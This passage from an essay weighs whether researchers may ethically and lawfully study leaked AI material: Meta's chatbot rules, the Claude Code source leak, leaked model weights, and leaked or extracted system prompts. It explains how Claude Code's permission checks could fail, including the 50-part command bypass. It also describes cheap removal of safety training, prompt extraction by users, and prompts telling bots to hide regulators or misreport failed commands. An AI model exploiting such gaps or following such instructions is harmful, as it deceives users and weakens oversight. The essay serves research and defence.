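Meta removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and said they were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, and declined to provide the updated document. Senator Edward J. Markey's office published a letter to Meta that cited the story and criticised the company's record on chatbots and young people's mental health. In 2026, Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for their wider reporting on Meta, which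 also covered fraudulent advertising.

The second story relied on a private chatbot conversation, which Reuters had permission to use. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had suffered a stroke, believed that a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" was a woman who had invited him to her apartment. He fell on his way to meet her and later died. His family gave Reuters the transcripts because they wanted to warn the public. Reuters used Meta's rules without the company's consent, but it got the intimate messages from the people with the best claim to speak for Wongbandue.

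### Fortune and the Mythos draft

In March 2026, Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve them. According to Nolan's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, the system the company used to manage its website made uploaded files public unless someone marked them as private. Most were images and other material left over from old blog posts, but the files also included a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos, and details of a private retreat for European chief executives.

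The draft described Mythos as Anthropic's most powerful model and as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company feared hackers could use such models to run large attacks, and that it planned to give defenders early access.

*Fortune* asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to assess the files, and Roy Paz of the security company LayerX also reviewed them. Nolan wrote that Paz and Pauwels had separately located and reviewed the documents, but Quartz reported that Nolan had found the exposed data and that both researchers assessed it at *Fortune*'s request. This matters ethically because a researcher who searches a company's unsecured files is helping to obtain the material, while one who reads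 what a reporter supplies is closer to secondary use.

*Fortune* told Anthropic about the problem before publishing, and the company closed access to the files. It blamed human error, described the documents as early drafts, and said no customer data or core systems were involved. It also confirmed that customers were already testing a new model that was "a step change" in performance. iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* mentions an archived copy of the draft. Days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

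The public-interest case is weaker here than in the Meta story. Anthropic was preparing to announce the model, so the public mostly learned about it sooner, and the files revealed no wrongdoing. Still, people had some reason to want to know that a company was testing a model it considered unusually dangerous. *Fortune* also kept the intrusion small. To show that the files included internal material, it mentioned an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave, but it did not name the employee.

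### Which reasons carry over to research

The public-interest argument carries over well to documents like Meta's. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called them "some of the best documentation out there" on what behavior to expect from these systems. A researcher could compare Meta's rules with its chatbot's answers without reading anyone's private messages.

The same argument is weaker for large personal datasets, because journalists usually need a specific suspicion before they intrude, while researchers often start with the data and look for patterns. Downloading a million stolen conversations to see what is in them would be a fishing expedition under the Guardian's code. A study would be easier to defend if it set out to learn how one chatbot had answered users who mentioned suicide and deleted everything else, although those users would be among the most vulnerable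 people in the data.

Journalists can also justify exposing someone by what that person did. A politician who lied to voters may have no good grounds to complain when a newspaper prints the proof. The users in a chat log have usually done nothing to justify exposure, and researchers are interested in them only as a group. Under research ethics norms, researchers therefore normally need the users' consent, or strong reasons to go without it. Researchers who need real conversations should first ask people to share their own, as Reuters did.

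Researchers also tend to keep more of the material than reporters do, because open-science rules push them to keep the whole dataset, while a newspaper can quote a few lines. Smith's experience at BuzzFeed News shows the danger of circulating raw files. In 2017, he published the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia, as a PDF with a link to an article that explained its status. "But then the PDF takes on a life of its own", he told the panel. A leaked dataset can lose its provenance statement just as easily.

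Journalists have the advantage of speed. Reuters' questions, for example, led Meta to change its rules within weeks. A research paper might appear long after a company has replaced the leaked document it analyses, which reduces the benefit of using the leak. But researchers also have less excuse for mistakes. Nieman Reports' *The Ethics of Leaks* observes that the pace of the news makes it harder to authenticate documents and question motives. A researcher with months to work can do both, and can get an ethics review.

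Journalists and researchers make different promises about sources. Journalists have a duty to protect confidential sources, and Horwitz does not disclose in his stories who supplied the Meta document. Ienca and Vayena require researchers to record where their material came from, which could expose an insider. Reuters also refuses to give unpublished material to the authorities voluntarily, whereas the team that studied Iron March promised its ethics board that it would report specific threats. Researchers may have less legal protection than reporters if a court demands a source's name. They should therefore decide what they can promise an insider before they accept a file, and may do better to send that person to a journalist.

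Researchers should adopt the newsroom habit of asking the subject of a story to respond before publication. Meta and Anthropic both confirmed that the leaked documents were genuine, which outsiders could not have established with the same certainty. Asking also gives a company the chance to correct a misreading or fix a fault. The company may threaten legal action or delete evidence, so researchers should record their findings first.

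### The researcher as expert reader

Pauwels's work for *Fortune* suggests another role for researchers. Newsrooms that receive a technical leak often need someone to judge whether it is plausible and explain what it means. A researcher can do this without building a dataset or publishing a paper on the leak, while the newsroom's editors and lawyers decide what to print. When a leak reveals one important fact about an AI company, this may achieve most of the public benefit of a study with much less copying of the leaked material.

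Collaboration between a newsroom and a researcher works best if the newsroom shows the researcher only the relevant files, on its own systems, and removes unneeded personal details. The researcher should know how the newsroom got the material and should not search for more of it. Afterwards, they should not use their access to start their own study without a separate ethics review.

Experts who read leaked material for a reporter remain responsible for what they do. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026) expects British publishers that follow its code to make sure outside contributors, including non-journalists, observe it. A university's ethics board might never hear about the work, because advising a reporter doesn't look like a research project. A researcher asked to read people's stolen conversations should consult the board anyway.

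The arrangement is also scientifically weak because the newsroom chooses the files and the question, so the expert may see only the most alarming pages, and readers cannot check the full analysis. Technical judgements made under deadline can also need correcting. *Fortune* updated its article on the Claude Code leak, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), with further comment from Anthropic and one source's clarifications of technical details. An expert reader can establish that a document is probably genuine and explain a passage in it, but a claim about how often a model misbehaves still needs a proper study.

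## May researchers study leaked model weights and source code?

Leaked model weights are more dangerous than leaked source code, which usually covers only the software around a model. Researchers can often justify studying leaked code when many people already run the product on their own computers, as long as they say that it leaked and do not pass it on. Studying leaked weights is much harder to justify, particularly now that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

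### Three leaked models

In October 2022, attackers broke into the systems of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-written stories and AI-made pictures. Its code and the weights of its image model soon appeared online, and hobbyists ran the model at home and merged it into new models.

The weights of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, leaked without anyone breaking into Meta's systems. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices, but too many people already had copies for the notices to stop the weights from spreading.

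In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People argued about what it was until Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, explained that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Mensch did not demand its removal and suggested that the uploader might credit the company.

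LLaMA mattered most to safety research because no freely available model was as good in early 2023. But a paper's use of LLaMA does not show that the researchers used the leaked copy, since Meta gave approved researchers the same files. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), for example, adjusted the internal activity of LLaMA-based models as they answered questions, and raised one model's score for truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. The result would be the same with a licensed or a leaked copy, but a sentence on how the researchers got the weights would show whether they had Meta's permission.

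The team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, tried to respect Meta's licence when it shared its work in 2023. It first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so nobody could run Vicuna without a copy of LLaMA. This avoided redistributing Meta's model, though people with a leaked copy could use the differences as easily as people with a licence.

### The Claude Code leak

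The largest recent leak involved the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which uses a Claude model to edit files and run commands on a user's computer. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 through npm, a public registry from which developers download software. The release was supposed to contain only a processed form of the code that people can hardly read. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) reports that the release also contained a 59.8-megabyte source map, a debugging file that links the processed code to the original. The leak exposed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,906 files.

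Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, publicly pointed out the file before dawn on the American east coast, and developers had copied and analysed the code by mid-morning. Anthropic told Axios that the leak was a packaging mistake "caused by human error, not a security breach", and that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. It was the second such mistake in just over a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. No model weights leaked, though the files included parts of Claude Code's system prompts and dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released, such as an assistant that keeps working while the user is away.

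Accounts differ on how people got the code. The Innovation Attorney writes that the source map itself was enough to reconstruct it, which would mean that Anthropic had sent the code to everyone who installed the update. Axios reports that the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, in which case someone had to follow the pointer to a place where Anthropic had not invited the public. Neither account involves breaking through a barrier, but the second is closer to entering without permission.

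Anthropic then used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove copies. According to Ars Technica, one notice named a repository, or online project folder, and nearly 100 copies of it. GitHub, which hosted them, disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories because Anthropic alleged in the notice that most of the copies infringed to the same extent. This account is more convincing than the many reports that Anthropic sent 8,100 takedown notices. GitHub had also applied an earlier Anthropic notice to an entire network of 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025).

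The network included many lawful copies of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public. One belonged to a developer known as Theo, who had only edited a set of instructions for the tool and held no leaked code, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Within hours, Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies. The problem extends beyond this case. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, about 18 per notice.

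By then, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the program in Python. According to O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote*, the rewrite, called Claw-Code, gained 100,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks) in one day. Its makers say it contains no proprietary Anthropic code.

People have called Claw-Code a "clean-room" rewrite. In a traditional clean room, one group studies the original program and describes what it does, and a second group that has never seen the original writes new code from the description. Jenkins notes that nobody has tested in court whether an AI rewrite counts. If the AI system or the person directing it had read the leaked files, it is hard to see how the two stages were separate. Researchers who study Claw-Code instead of the original therefore still have to explain where it came from. They also learn less, because a rewrite may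 not reproduce the original's safety checks.

### What researchers learned from the code

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which appeared two weeks after the leak, describes how the program works. The model can access a user's files only by requesting a tool, and separate code allows or blocks the request. This matters for safety because tricking the model does not give an attacker control of the checks.

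A request passes through several of these checks, and any of them can stop it:

1. The program hides from the model any tool that the user has banned completely.
2. It compares the request with the user's rules. A rule that forbids something always beats a rule that allows it, so a ban on all shell commands overrides permission to run one particular test.
3. If no rule applies, the user's chosen mode decides what happens. Modes range from approving a plan in advance to skipping most questions.
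4. In one mode, a separate AI classifier judges whether the action is safe.
5. An approved command may still run in a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network.

Users can also add their own programs to block or change requests. When they reopen a session, permissions they gave only for that session do not return.

Liu and colleagues also explain how these protections can fail together. For commands with more than 50 parts, Claude Code stopped checking each part against the user's bans, which had frozen the screen, and showed one general approval prompt instead. That is weak protection, since users approve about 93% of such requests. Anthropic has fixed two other flaws, which let a project's code run before the user was asked whether they trusted the project.

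These findings are useful to anyone who lets an AI agent run commands, but not all of them came from the leak. Anthropic had published the 93% figure itself. The security company Check Point had found the two flaws in how projects start, and at least one has an official identifier from 2025, well before the leak. Other security researchers had documented the problem with long commands. The leaked code let Liu and colleagues explain how the checks fit together and why a flaw in the order of the checks could defeat several of them at once.

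The code also cannot show what most users get. Liu and colleagues read one version, in which hidden settings determine whether some features exist. If one setting is off, the program has no AI classifier. They acknowledge that source code cannot confirm which settings Anthropic uses for its customers, or why it made a design choice. Researchers who base a safety claim on the code therefore also need to test the released product.

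*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the code of eleven AI agents, most of them built for programming. Only the Claude Code source came from a leak. The other ten agents, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, had public code. One main finding was that none of the eleven ran on a general-purpose toolkit for building agents, which would have been nearly as informative without Claude Code. The leak was more important for the paper's description of Claude Code itself, such as how it decides which actions can safely run at the same time.

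The two studies also show how hard it is to check work on leaked code. Barbaste and colleagues count 43 tools in Claude Code, while Liu and colleagues count as many as 54, of which only 19 are always available. They may have counted differently, but a reader who wants to check has to find a copy of the leaked files, which Anthropic has tried to remove.

### Was the code "unauthorized"?

Liu and colleagues state in a disclaimer that all their materials came from publicly available online sources and that they "have not used any private, confidential, or unauthorized materials". Their methods appendix says the code came from "a publicly available npm package extraction" of version 2.1.88, with about 512,000 lines. Anthropic released that version by mistake, and the line count matches that of the leaked code.

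The disclaimer can be defended. Anthropic put the package on a public registry, so people had permission to download it and nobody had to steal anything. By mid-April thousands of people had read the code, so it was hardly confidential. The disclaimer also acknowledges that Anthropic owns the rights to the code.

But permission to install a program does not include permission to reconstruct and analyse code that its owner included by accident. Anthropic had called the release an error and asked GitHub to remove direct copies, and the news was widely reported two weeks before the paper appeared. The code was "publicly available", but whether its release was "unauthorized" depends on the owner's decision, and Anthropic had not decided to publish it. Thomas and colleagues include accidental disclosure among the three routes that define data of illicit origin. The disclaimer mentions neither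 the accident nor the takedown notice, so a reader who had missed the news would think Claude Code was open source.

The study's wording matters more here than its use of the code. The study exposed no private individuals, and the code had already spread beyond anyone's control. The researchers could have defended the use openly in two sentences, saying that Anthropic had released the code by mistake and that they thought the public interest in a widely used agent justified studying it.

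Barbaste and colleagues are more open about their copy. They call it a "circulated source snapshot", connect it to the exposure in March, and describe their Claude Code analysis as "the weakest link on reproducibility" because the copy was not an official release. They suggest testing their claims against Anthropic's published software kit and the current program's behaviour. This is good scientific practice, but it doesn't settle whether they should have used the copy.

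Some research has avoided using the leaked files. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) analysed 13 open-source programming agents and left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source. Rombaut's stated reason was methodological, as he wanted readers to be able to check every claim against a fixed public version. He could still show that most of these agents combine several simple control methods, but he could not examine the internals of Claude Code, one of the most popular products.

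*SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, needed only the size of Claude Code as an example of a large agent, and took it from press reports. Researchers can often use public documents to study what a company discloses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, used Claude Code as its sample entry because the product was so well documented. Such documents can show that a company promises a permission system, but not whether the code that implements it has a gap.

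### The law for someone who knows about a leak

The law treats people who know they are receiving leaked material differently from those who don't, and a researcher who writes about a famous leak can hardly claim not to have known. The table gives the main rules in three jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Trade secrets | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| United States | It can be unlawful to use a secret that one knows came from theft, from a breach of duty or, in some circumstances, from a mistake | Fair use may permit copying for research, but courts decide case by case |
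| European Union | It is unlawful to use a secret if one knew, or should have known, that it came from someone who was disclosing it unlawfully | Research organisations may copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access |
| United Kingdom | A duty of confidence can bind a stranger who realises that information is confidential | There are exceptions for non-commercial research, and the one for computer analysis requires lawful access |

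Trade secret law protects only information that is still secret, which helps people who study Claude Code. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must also have taken reasonable measures to protect the information. The Innovation Attorney argues that publishing the code on a public registry badly damages a trade secret claim, especially since Anthropic had made a similar mistake before. It says Anthropic's best remaining claim would be against people who knowingly use the code to build a competing commercial product. An academic who describes the design is in a safer position.

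The case is different if an intruder stole a closed model's weights and passed them to a small group, because the developer could argue that it had protected the weights and that they were still secret. A researcher who knowingly used them could then be liable in the United States, even with no part in the theft. A leak by a customer's employee, as with miqu, could have the same result, because the employee probably owed the developer a duty of confidentiality.

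In Britain, someone who finds accidentally leaked material may still have a duty to keep it confidential. In the *Spycatcher* case of 1988, Lord Goff gave the example of an obviously confidential document blown by an electric fan out of a window into a crowded street, and thought that a passer-by who picked it up could have such a duty. He also recognised that the duty ends once the information is generally available. A researcher who found the Claude Code archive in its first minutes online might therefore have had a duty of confidentiality that no longer applied to someone who read about it in April.

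Copyright still applies after code is published, so it is the larger risk for people who use widely copied code. Downloading a program makes a copy of it, and American courts have sometimes allowed such copying for study. Jenkins cites cases involving Sega and Sony, in which courts let companies copy software to make their own products work with it. But those companies had started from products they could lawfully buy. In *Atari Games v. Nintendo* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected a fair-use defence for copies of source code that Atari had obtained from the US Copyright Office by making a false statement. In 2021 the Supreme Court doubted that bad faith has any role in fair use, so the older decision may carry less weight now.

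Anthropic's copyright claim is also weaker because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. At least part of the program is probably still protected, since people directed the work and may have chosen and arranged the result. It is similarly unclear whether US copyright protects model weights, because a training process sets the numbers. A researcher should not rely on either argument without a lawyer.

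Laboratories also need to check the law where they work. Liu and colleagues are based in the United Arab Emirates and Britain, so American fair use might not protect them. Britain's exception for computer analysis covers only material the researcher has lawful access to, and a copy reconstructed from an accidental release probably does not qualify.

The legality of a study doesn't determine whether it is ethical. A study of leaked code could be worthwhile and still infringe copyright, and a lawful study could teach attackers something dangerous.

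### Inspecting deployed products

The argument for studying leaked code is strongest when people already rely on the product and cannot inspect it. Claude Code can delete files and send data over a network, so its users have good reason to want outsiders to check its safeguards. Liu and colleagues cite the AI Agent Index, which found that developers had published agent-specific safety documents for only 13.3% of the agents surveyed.

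Attackers can read leaked code too. The Innovation Attorney reports warnings from security researchers that the leak could help someone design a malicious project that makes Claude Code run commands before the user has agreed to trust the project. This gives defenders a reason to read the code, provided they report any new flaw to the developer and don't publish it until it is fixed.

Critics can reply that regularly using leaks weakens security norms. Security researchers usually tell a company about an exposed file before they tell the public, as *Fortune* did with Anthropic's draft files on its Mythos model. If the field rewards the use of leaks, whoever finds the next one could be encouraged to download everything before reporting it. The risk is greatest in the first hours, when a private report might still stop a file from spreading.

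Developers might also respond by trusting researchers less, which could be a serious loss because researchers can't answer some questions without developers' cooperation. A company that sees academics analysing its accidental releases may give them fewer documents or less access to its models. There is little evidence either way. After the LLaMA leak, Meta went on to release Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone to download under a licence. But Meta is only one company and had its own commercial reasons for openness, so a developer that depends on secrecy might react differently.

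The case for inspection seems stronger for code like Claude Code's. The leak harmed Anthropic mainly by showing competitors its plans, and an analysis of permission checks adds little to that harm. Researchers can reduce the remaining harm by leaving out unreleased features irrelevant to safety, quoting only the lines they need, and not hosting the files. Before opening the files, they should also ask whether testing the public product would answer their question.

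### What leaked weights add now

Leaked weights should be judged differently because every additional copy of a powerful model is another that someone can steal or misuse. Anyone who holds a copy can also retrain it to stop it refusing harmful requests. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues largely undid the safety training of one version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A laboratory that keeps leaked weights on an ordinary university server may be giving thieves an easier target than the developer did.

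*BadLlama* used weights that Meta had deliberately released. In 2023, open-weight models were far behind the best closed ones, so findings about them might not have applied to the systems people were worried about. Now that the gap is a few months, researchers can study hidden reasoning, deception or the removal of safeguards in open-weight models of similar ability. They can also publish the exact model they used so others can repeat the work.

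Leaked weights could still help answer some questions about a particular closed model, such as whether its developer trained it to favour certain companies, or whether it has a hidden ability that the developer's tests missed. Testing the model from outside may not settle these questions. A delay of a few months also matters if the newest models can do something dangerous that older ones cannot.

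Researchers would learn the most from the models that are most dangerous to copy. If the weights of such a model leak to a small group, researchers should report the leak to the developer and the authorities instead of downloading them. They can then ask to run tests on the developer's machines. This has the drawback of giving the developer some control over what outsiders learn, but it does not create another copy.

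If criminals were already widely using leaked weights, defenders might need to study the model itself to recognise attacks made with it or to test a countermeasure. A few teams could do this on isolated computers, with outside approval, and delete the weights afterwards. They should not publish improved versions or instructions for running the model on cheaper hardware, since that would help more people use it.

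Researchers would also have to check that the file was genuine, because they might otherwise blame the developer for disturbing behaviour that the leaker had introduced.

Each query to a restricted model without permission is a further act of unauthorised access, so even well-intentioned research that relies on such queries is not secondary use of already public material. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos to eleven launch partners and some forty other organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than most people. Outsiders gained access to it anyway in April 2026.

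### Openly released models of disputed origin

Researchers can also face an ethical problem with a model that never leaked. Pythia is a set of language models that the non-profit group EleutherAI published in 2023 for scientific study. It is unusually useful because EleutherAI saved 154 versions of each model during training and recorded the order of the training data, so researchers can trace when a model learned something. But the training data, a collection called the Pile, included Books3, which held nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site.

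EleutherAI had every right to release Pythia's weights. The wrong was the earlier copying of books into the model's training data without the authors' permission. Most studies of Pythia's inner workings do those authors little further harm, because the researchers never read or reproduce the books. A study that makes the model recite long passages is different, because it could publish the authors' text again. A study that downloads Books3, the collection containing the books, to compare the model with its training data is also different. The site that hosted Books3 removed it in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish rights group, so a researcher who keeps a copy is holding withdrawn material.

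A rule against using any model trained on pirated books would prevent a great deal of research and might be hard to apply consistently. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Most developers disclose too little about their training data for an outsider to know whether they did the same. The rule would therefore penalise EleutherAI for being open about its data while sparing companies that disclose nothing.

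Better alternatives are appearing, which weakens the argument that researchers have no choice. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, along with models trained on it. A new project could start with these if it does not need Pythia's saved versions or a comparison with earlier results.

Some open-weight models may have been trained on the answers of another company's stronger model, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models. If the accusations are true, the companies probably broke a contract, but they did not expose anyone's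 private life, and they released the weights deliberately.

Safety researchers have good reasons to study these models. Many people already use them, and tests could show whether a distilled model copies the original's abilities without its caution. Banning such research would do little to protect the American companies' commercial interests, because testing a downloaded model takes nothing more from them. The accusations are also still disputed, and the companies making similar complaints compete with the ones they accuse.

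A model's disputed origin does affect how researchers should interpret their results. Suppose a Chinese model and an American model both flatter their users. If the Chinese model learned from the American one's answers, the shared habit is weaker evidence that AI systems develop it independently. Researchers should mention a credible allegation of distillation when they describe a model, and avoid treating the two models as separate cases until they have checked whether one learned from the other.

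## May researchers study leaked system prompts?

The Claude Code leak included parts of some system prompts, but most leaked prompts come from users who got a chatbot to reveal its instructions. Studying leaked prompts is easier to justify than studying stolen weights or private conversations, because most describe a product and anyone can already read them. Researchers still have to protect the few people whose details appear in the prompts. They also have to be careful what they infer, since a leaked prompt may be incomplete or partly invented.

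### What hidden instructions reveal

In October 2026, Dan Saltman, whose company Redact sells tools for deleting social media posts, found instructions to an AI that were in the source code of WhatsApp's help pages but did not appear on the screen. As Saltman (2026) explains in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe tells users that they can complain to a data protection regulator. But the hidden text on the page about deleting an account read: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Another note told the AI not to cite privacy law once a user had mentioned a lawyer.

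KIberblick's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) reports that Redact found 102 such notes on 80 pages, most of them harmless. WhatsApp said that the notes were meant for its support chatbot and that a bug had exposed them. According to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), WhatsApp explained that support bots should give advice about its features, not about the law. That may justify telling a bot not to interpret legislation, but it is a poor reason for telling it not to mention the regulator when someone can't delete their account, especially since the company's own policy mentions the right to complain.

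These notes were extra material for the bot, not its system prompt, and nobody had to extract them. But they show that outsiders can learn things from reading instructions that they could not learn from testing alone. A tester might notice that the bot never mentioned regulators, but could not tell whether WhatsApp had told it not to or the model tended to answer that way.

The WhatsApp notes are also unusually easy to authenticate. KIberblick points out that an archived copy of the page from 9 October contains the sentence about regulators, while a copy from 18 October does not. WhatsApp also confirmed what the notes were for. Researchers who use leaked system prompts rarely have either kind of evidence.

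### How the collections grew

Users have been exposing system prompts since the early days of commercial chatbots. One well-known example was Microsoft's prompt for its Bing chatbot, which, as The Verge recalls in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, instructed the bot to keep its internal name, "Sydney", a secret. Volunteers now gather such texts in public collections on GitHub. By July 2025, the most popular collection had about 65,900 stars, according to Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*

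Some of the prompts in these collections were never leaked. The collections contain prompts that users extracted from ChatGPT and Claude, prompts from open-source programs, which were never secret, and official texts copied from companies' websites. One collection holds more than a thousand prompts for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a single purpose, such as teaching German to beginners. Researchers therefore need to record how each prompt became public, or at least separate the official ones from the rest, because one provenance statement for a whole collection is not enough.

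### What the official Claude prompts leave out

Patsakis and colleagues compared five official Claude prompts with leaked prompts for the same models. They used a program to sort each paragraph of the prompts by its main subject, such as safety policy or the use of tools like web search.

| Average for the five pairs | Official prompts | Leaked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
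| Share of text on safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share of text on tools and protocols | 17.1% | 57.2% |

The leaked prompts look more like an operating manual than the official ones do. The official prompts alone give the impression that Anthropic mostly instructs Claude on how to behave responsibly. The difference matters for safety because an AI system that can search the web or edit files can do harm through its tools, and outsiders cannot check instructions they have never seen.

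Safety policy makes up a smaller percentage of Anthropic's leaked prompts than of its official ones, but only because the leaked prompts contain so much other text. Multiplying average prompt length by the average percentage gives roughly 1,800 words of safety policy in a leaked prompt and 1,060 in an official one.

Anthropic also has an innocent explanation for much of the difference. It says on its page *System prompts* that, for current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. If the leaked prompts came from chats with search and other tools turned on, they would naturally contain more about tools. The comparison would then be between two settings of the same product, and would not show that Anthropic's public statement was false.

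The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers only Anthropic, because Patsakis and colleagues found no comparable archive of official prompts from another company in their collections. In four of the pairs, between 76% and 94% of the five-word runs in the official prompt also appeared in the leaked one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 38% did, perhaps because the leaked copy came from a different version. Without that pair, the gap in length changes little, and the leaked prompts are still about six times as long as the official ones.

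The sorting program is a bigger problem for the percentages. In a small check, it was right about only four of six paragraphs it had labelled as safety policy and four of six it had labelled as tool instructions. It also gives each paragraph only one label, so a rule against searching for dangerous material might count as a tool instruction. The finding that the leaked prompts are much longer is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for the share of their text about safety.

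Even so, the study shows how large the unpublished part of Anthropic's prompts might be and what it covers. Anthropic says openly that other versions exist, but readers could not learn these details from its page of official prompts.

### Instructions that work against users

Lin and colleagues asked whether the instructions in 88 products protected users or worked against them. They used eight categories, including honesty, privacy, and whether a product discloses that it is an AI. A Claude model proposed labels for individual passages, six trained people checked the proposals, and three experts made the final decisions. The experts called an instruction problematic only if all three agreed, which reduced the risk of accusing a company unfairly.

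The final set contained 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had them in all eight categories, and 34 had at least one problematic instruction. One prompt required the AI to work a user's personal information into its answers "subtly" and never reveal that it was doing so. Another instructed an AI to assume that a command had succeeded if the expected output did not appear, which could lead a programmer to rely on work that had failed.

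The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline. One barred the AI from ever suggesting that a conversation should end. Such a rule may do more harm to a lonely user than some of the instructions the experts counted as problematic.

Anthropic scored best in the audit, with an average of 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. This ranking may be unreliable, because one of Anthropic's Claude models proposed the labels and longer prompts have more room for protective instructions. People reviewed the model's work and could add passages it had missed, but reviewers can reject a wrong label more easily than they can notice a missing one.

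An instruction also does not prove that the product follows it. Neumann and colleagues cite research in which models failed to follow their system prompts consistently, particularly in long conversations. As with leaked source code, researchers should therefore test the product before claiming that it has deceived anyone. If the text is genuine, the instruction is still evidence of what the developer wanted.

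### What users think of secrecy

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 prompts from nine sources to find out what companies and individuals put in them. They then surveyed 109 people, and about 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts, though roughly a fifth of all participants said it depended on the situation. Some of them cared most when an AI gave legal, medical or financial advice.

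Most participants also accepted general arguments against companies disclosing their prompts, with 72.5% agreeing that disclosure could create security risks and 57% that people might misuse the prompts. They were less worried about harm to a company's brand. Only 27% wanted to see complete prompts, while 23% preferred a summary.

These answers support disclosure by companies more than leaks, since a person can want a summary of a chatbot's rules without wanting strangers to extract the full text. The participants were also a small, English-speaking group, and most used AI at least several times a week, so they may not represent users in general.

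It is less clear that the researchers needed so many leaked prompts. Only 32 of the 1,309 came from official sources, and 1,107 were for custom GPTs. Before analysing the full set, the researchers had found seven main themes in 41 prompts that were either official or from open-source projects. Their revised list, based on the full set, also had seven topics and was not very different. The larger collection was useful for checking that the themes also appeared in custom GPTs, but the researchers could have learned most of what they needed for the survey from prompts that nobody had extracted.

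The other two studies have a stronger case for needing leaked material. Officially published prompts cannot show what companies left out of them, and an audit limited to companies that publish their prompts would miss the products of companies with the most to hide.

### Is a leaked prompt genuine?

Chatbots sometimes make things up, so a text that looks like a system prompt may be partly invented. The person who posted it could also have edited it. The maintainers of the collections told Lin and colleagues that they guard against this by obtaining a prompt several times in separate chats to see whether the text stays the same, and by checking that it makes sense for the product. A consistent text is unlikely to be an invention, but every copy may still leave out the same section.

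Researchers can do two further checks themselves. The better one is to compare a leaked prompt with an official one, as Patsakis and colleagues did, but this is possible for very few products and cannot confirm the parts that the company has not published. The high overlap in four of the Claude pairs shows that the leaks contained real text from Anthropic. This makes the remaining 17,000 or so words more believable but does not prove that they are accurate.

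The other check is whether separate collections agree. Lin and colleagues found that another collection covered the same product for 50 of their 88 prompts. In 22 cases the two texts overlapped by more than 70%, and eight pairs were almost identical. For the other 38 products they had to rely on the maintainers' word. Patsakis and colleagues used a stricter standard and found no close match for 341 of their 407 prompts.

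Two copies of a leaked prompt can differ even when both are genuine, because companies change their prompts often and some collectors save the tool instructions while others don't. Matching copies don't prove that a prompt is genuine, since one collector may have copied it from the other, in which case the two files count as only one piece of evidence.

Differences between collectors are especially misleading in studies of change over time. In the official prompts for Claude's Sonnet models, Anthropic added or removed an average of about 1,300 words between releases. In one collection's leaked Claude prompts, the average change was about 15,000 words. Anthropic probably did not rewrite its unpublished instructions that much each time, so some of the difference must come from what the collector captured.

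This casts some doubt on Lin and colleagues' finding that prompts more than tripled in length between 2024 and the end of 2025 and became more protective. Some of that growth is probably real, since the official Claude prompts grew too, but collectors may also have become better at getting complete texts.

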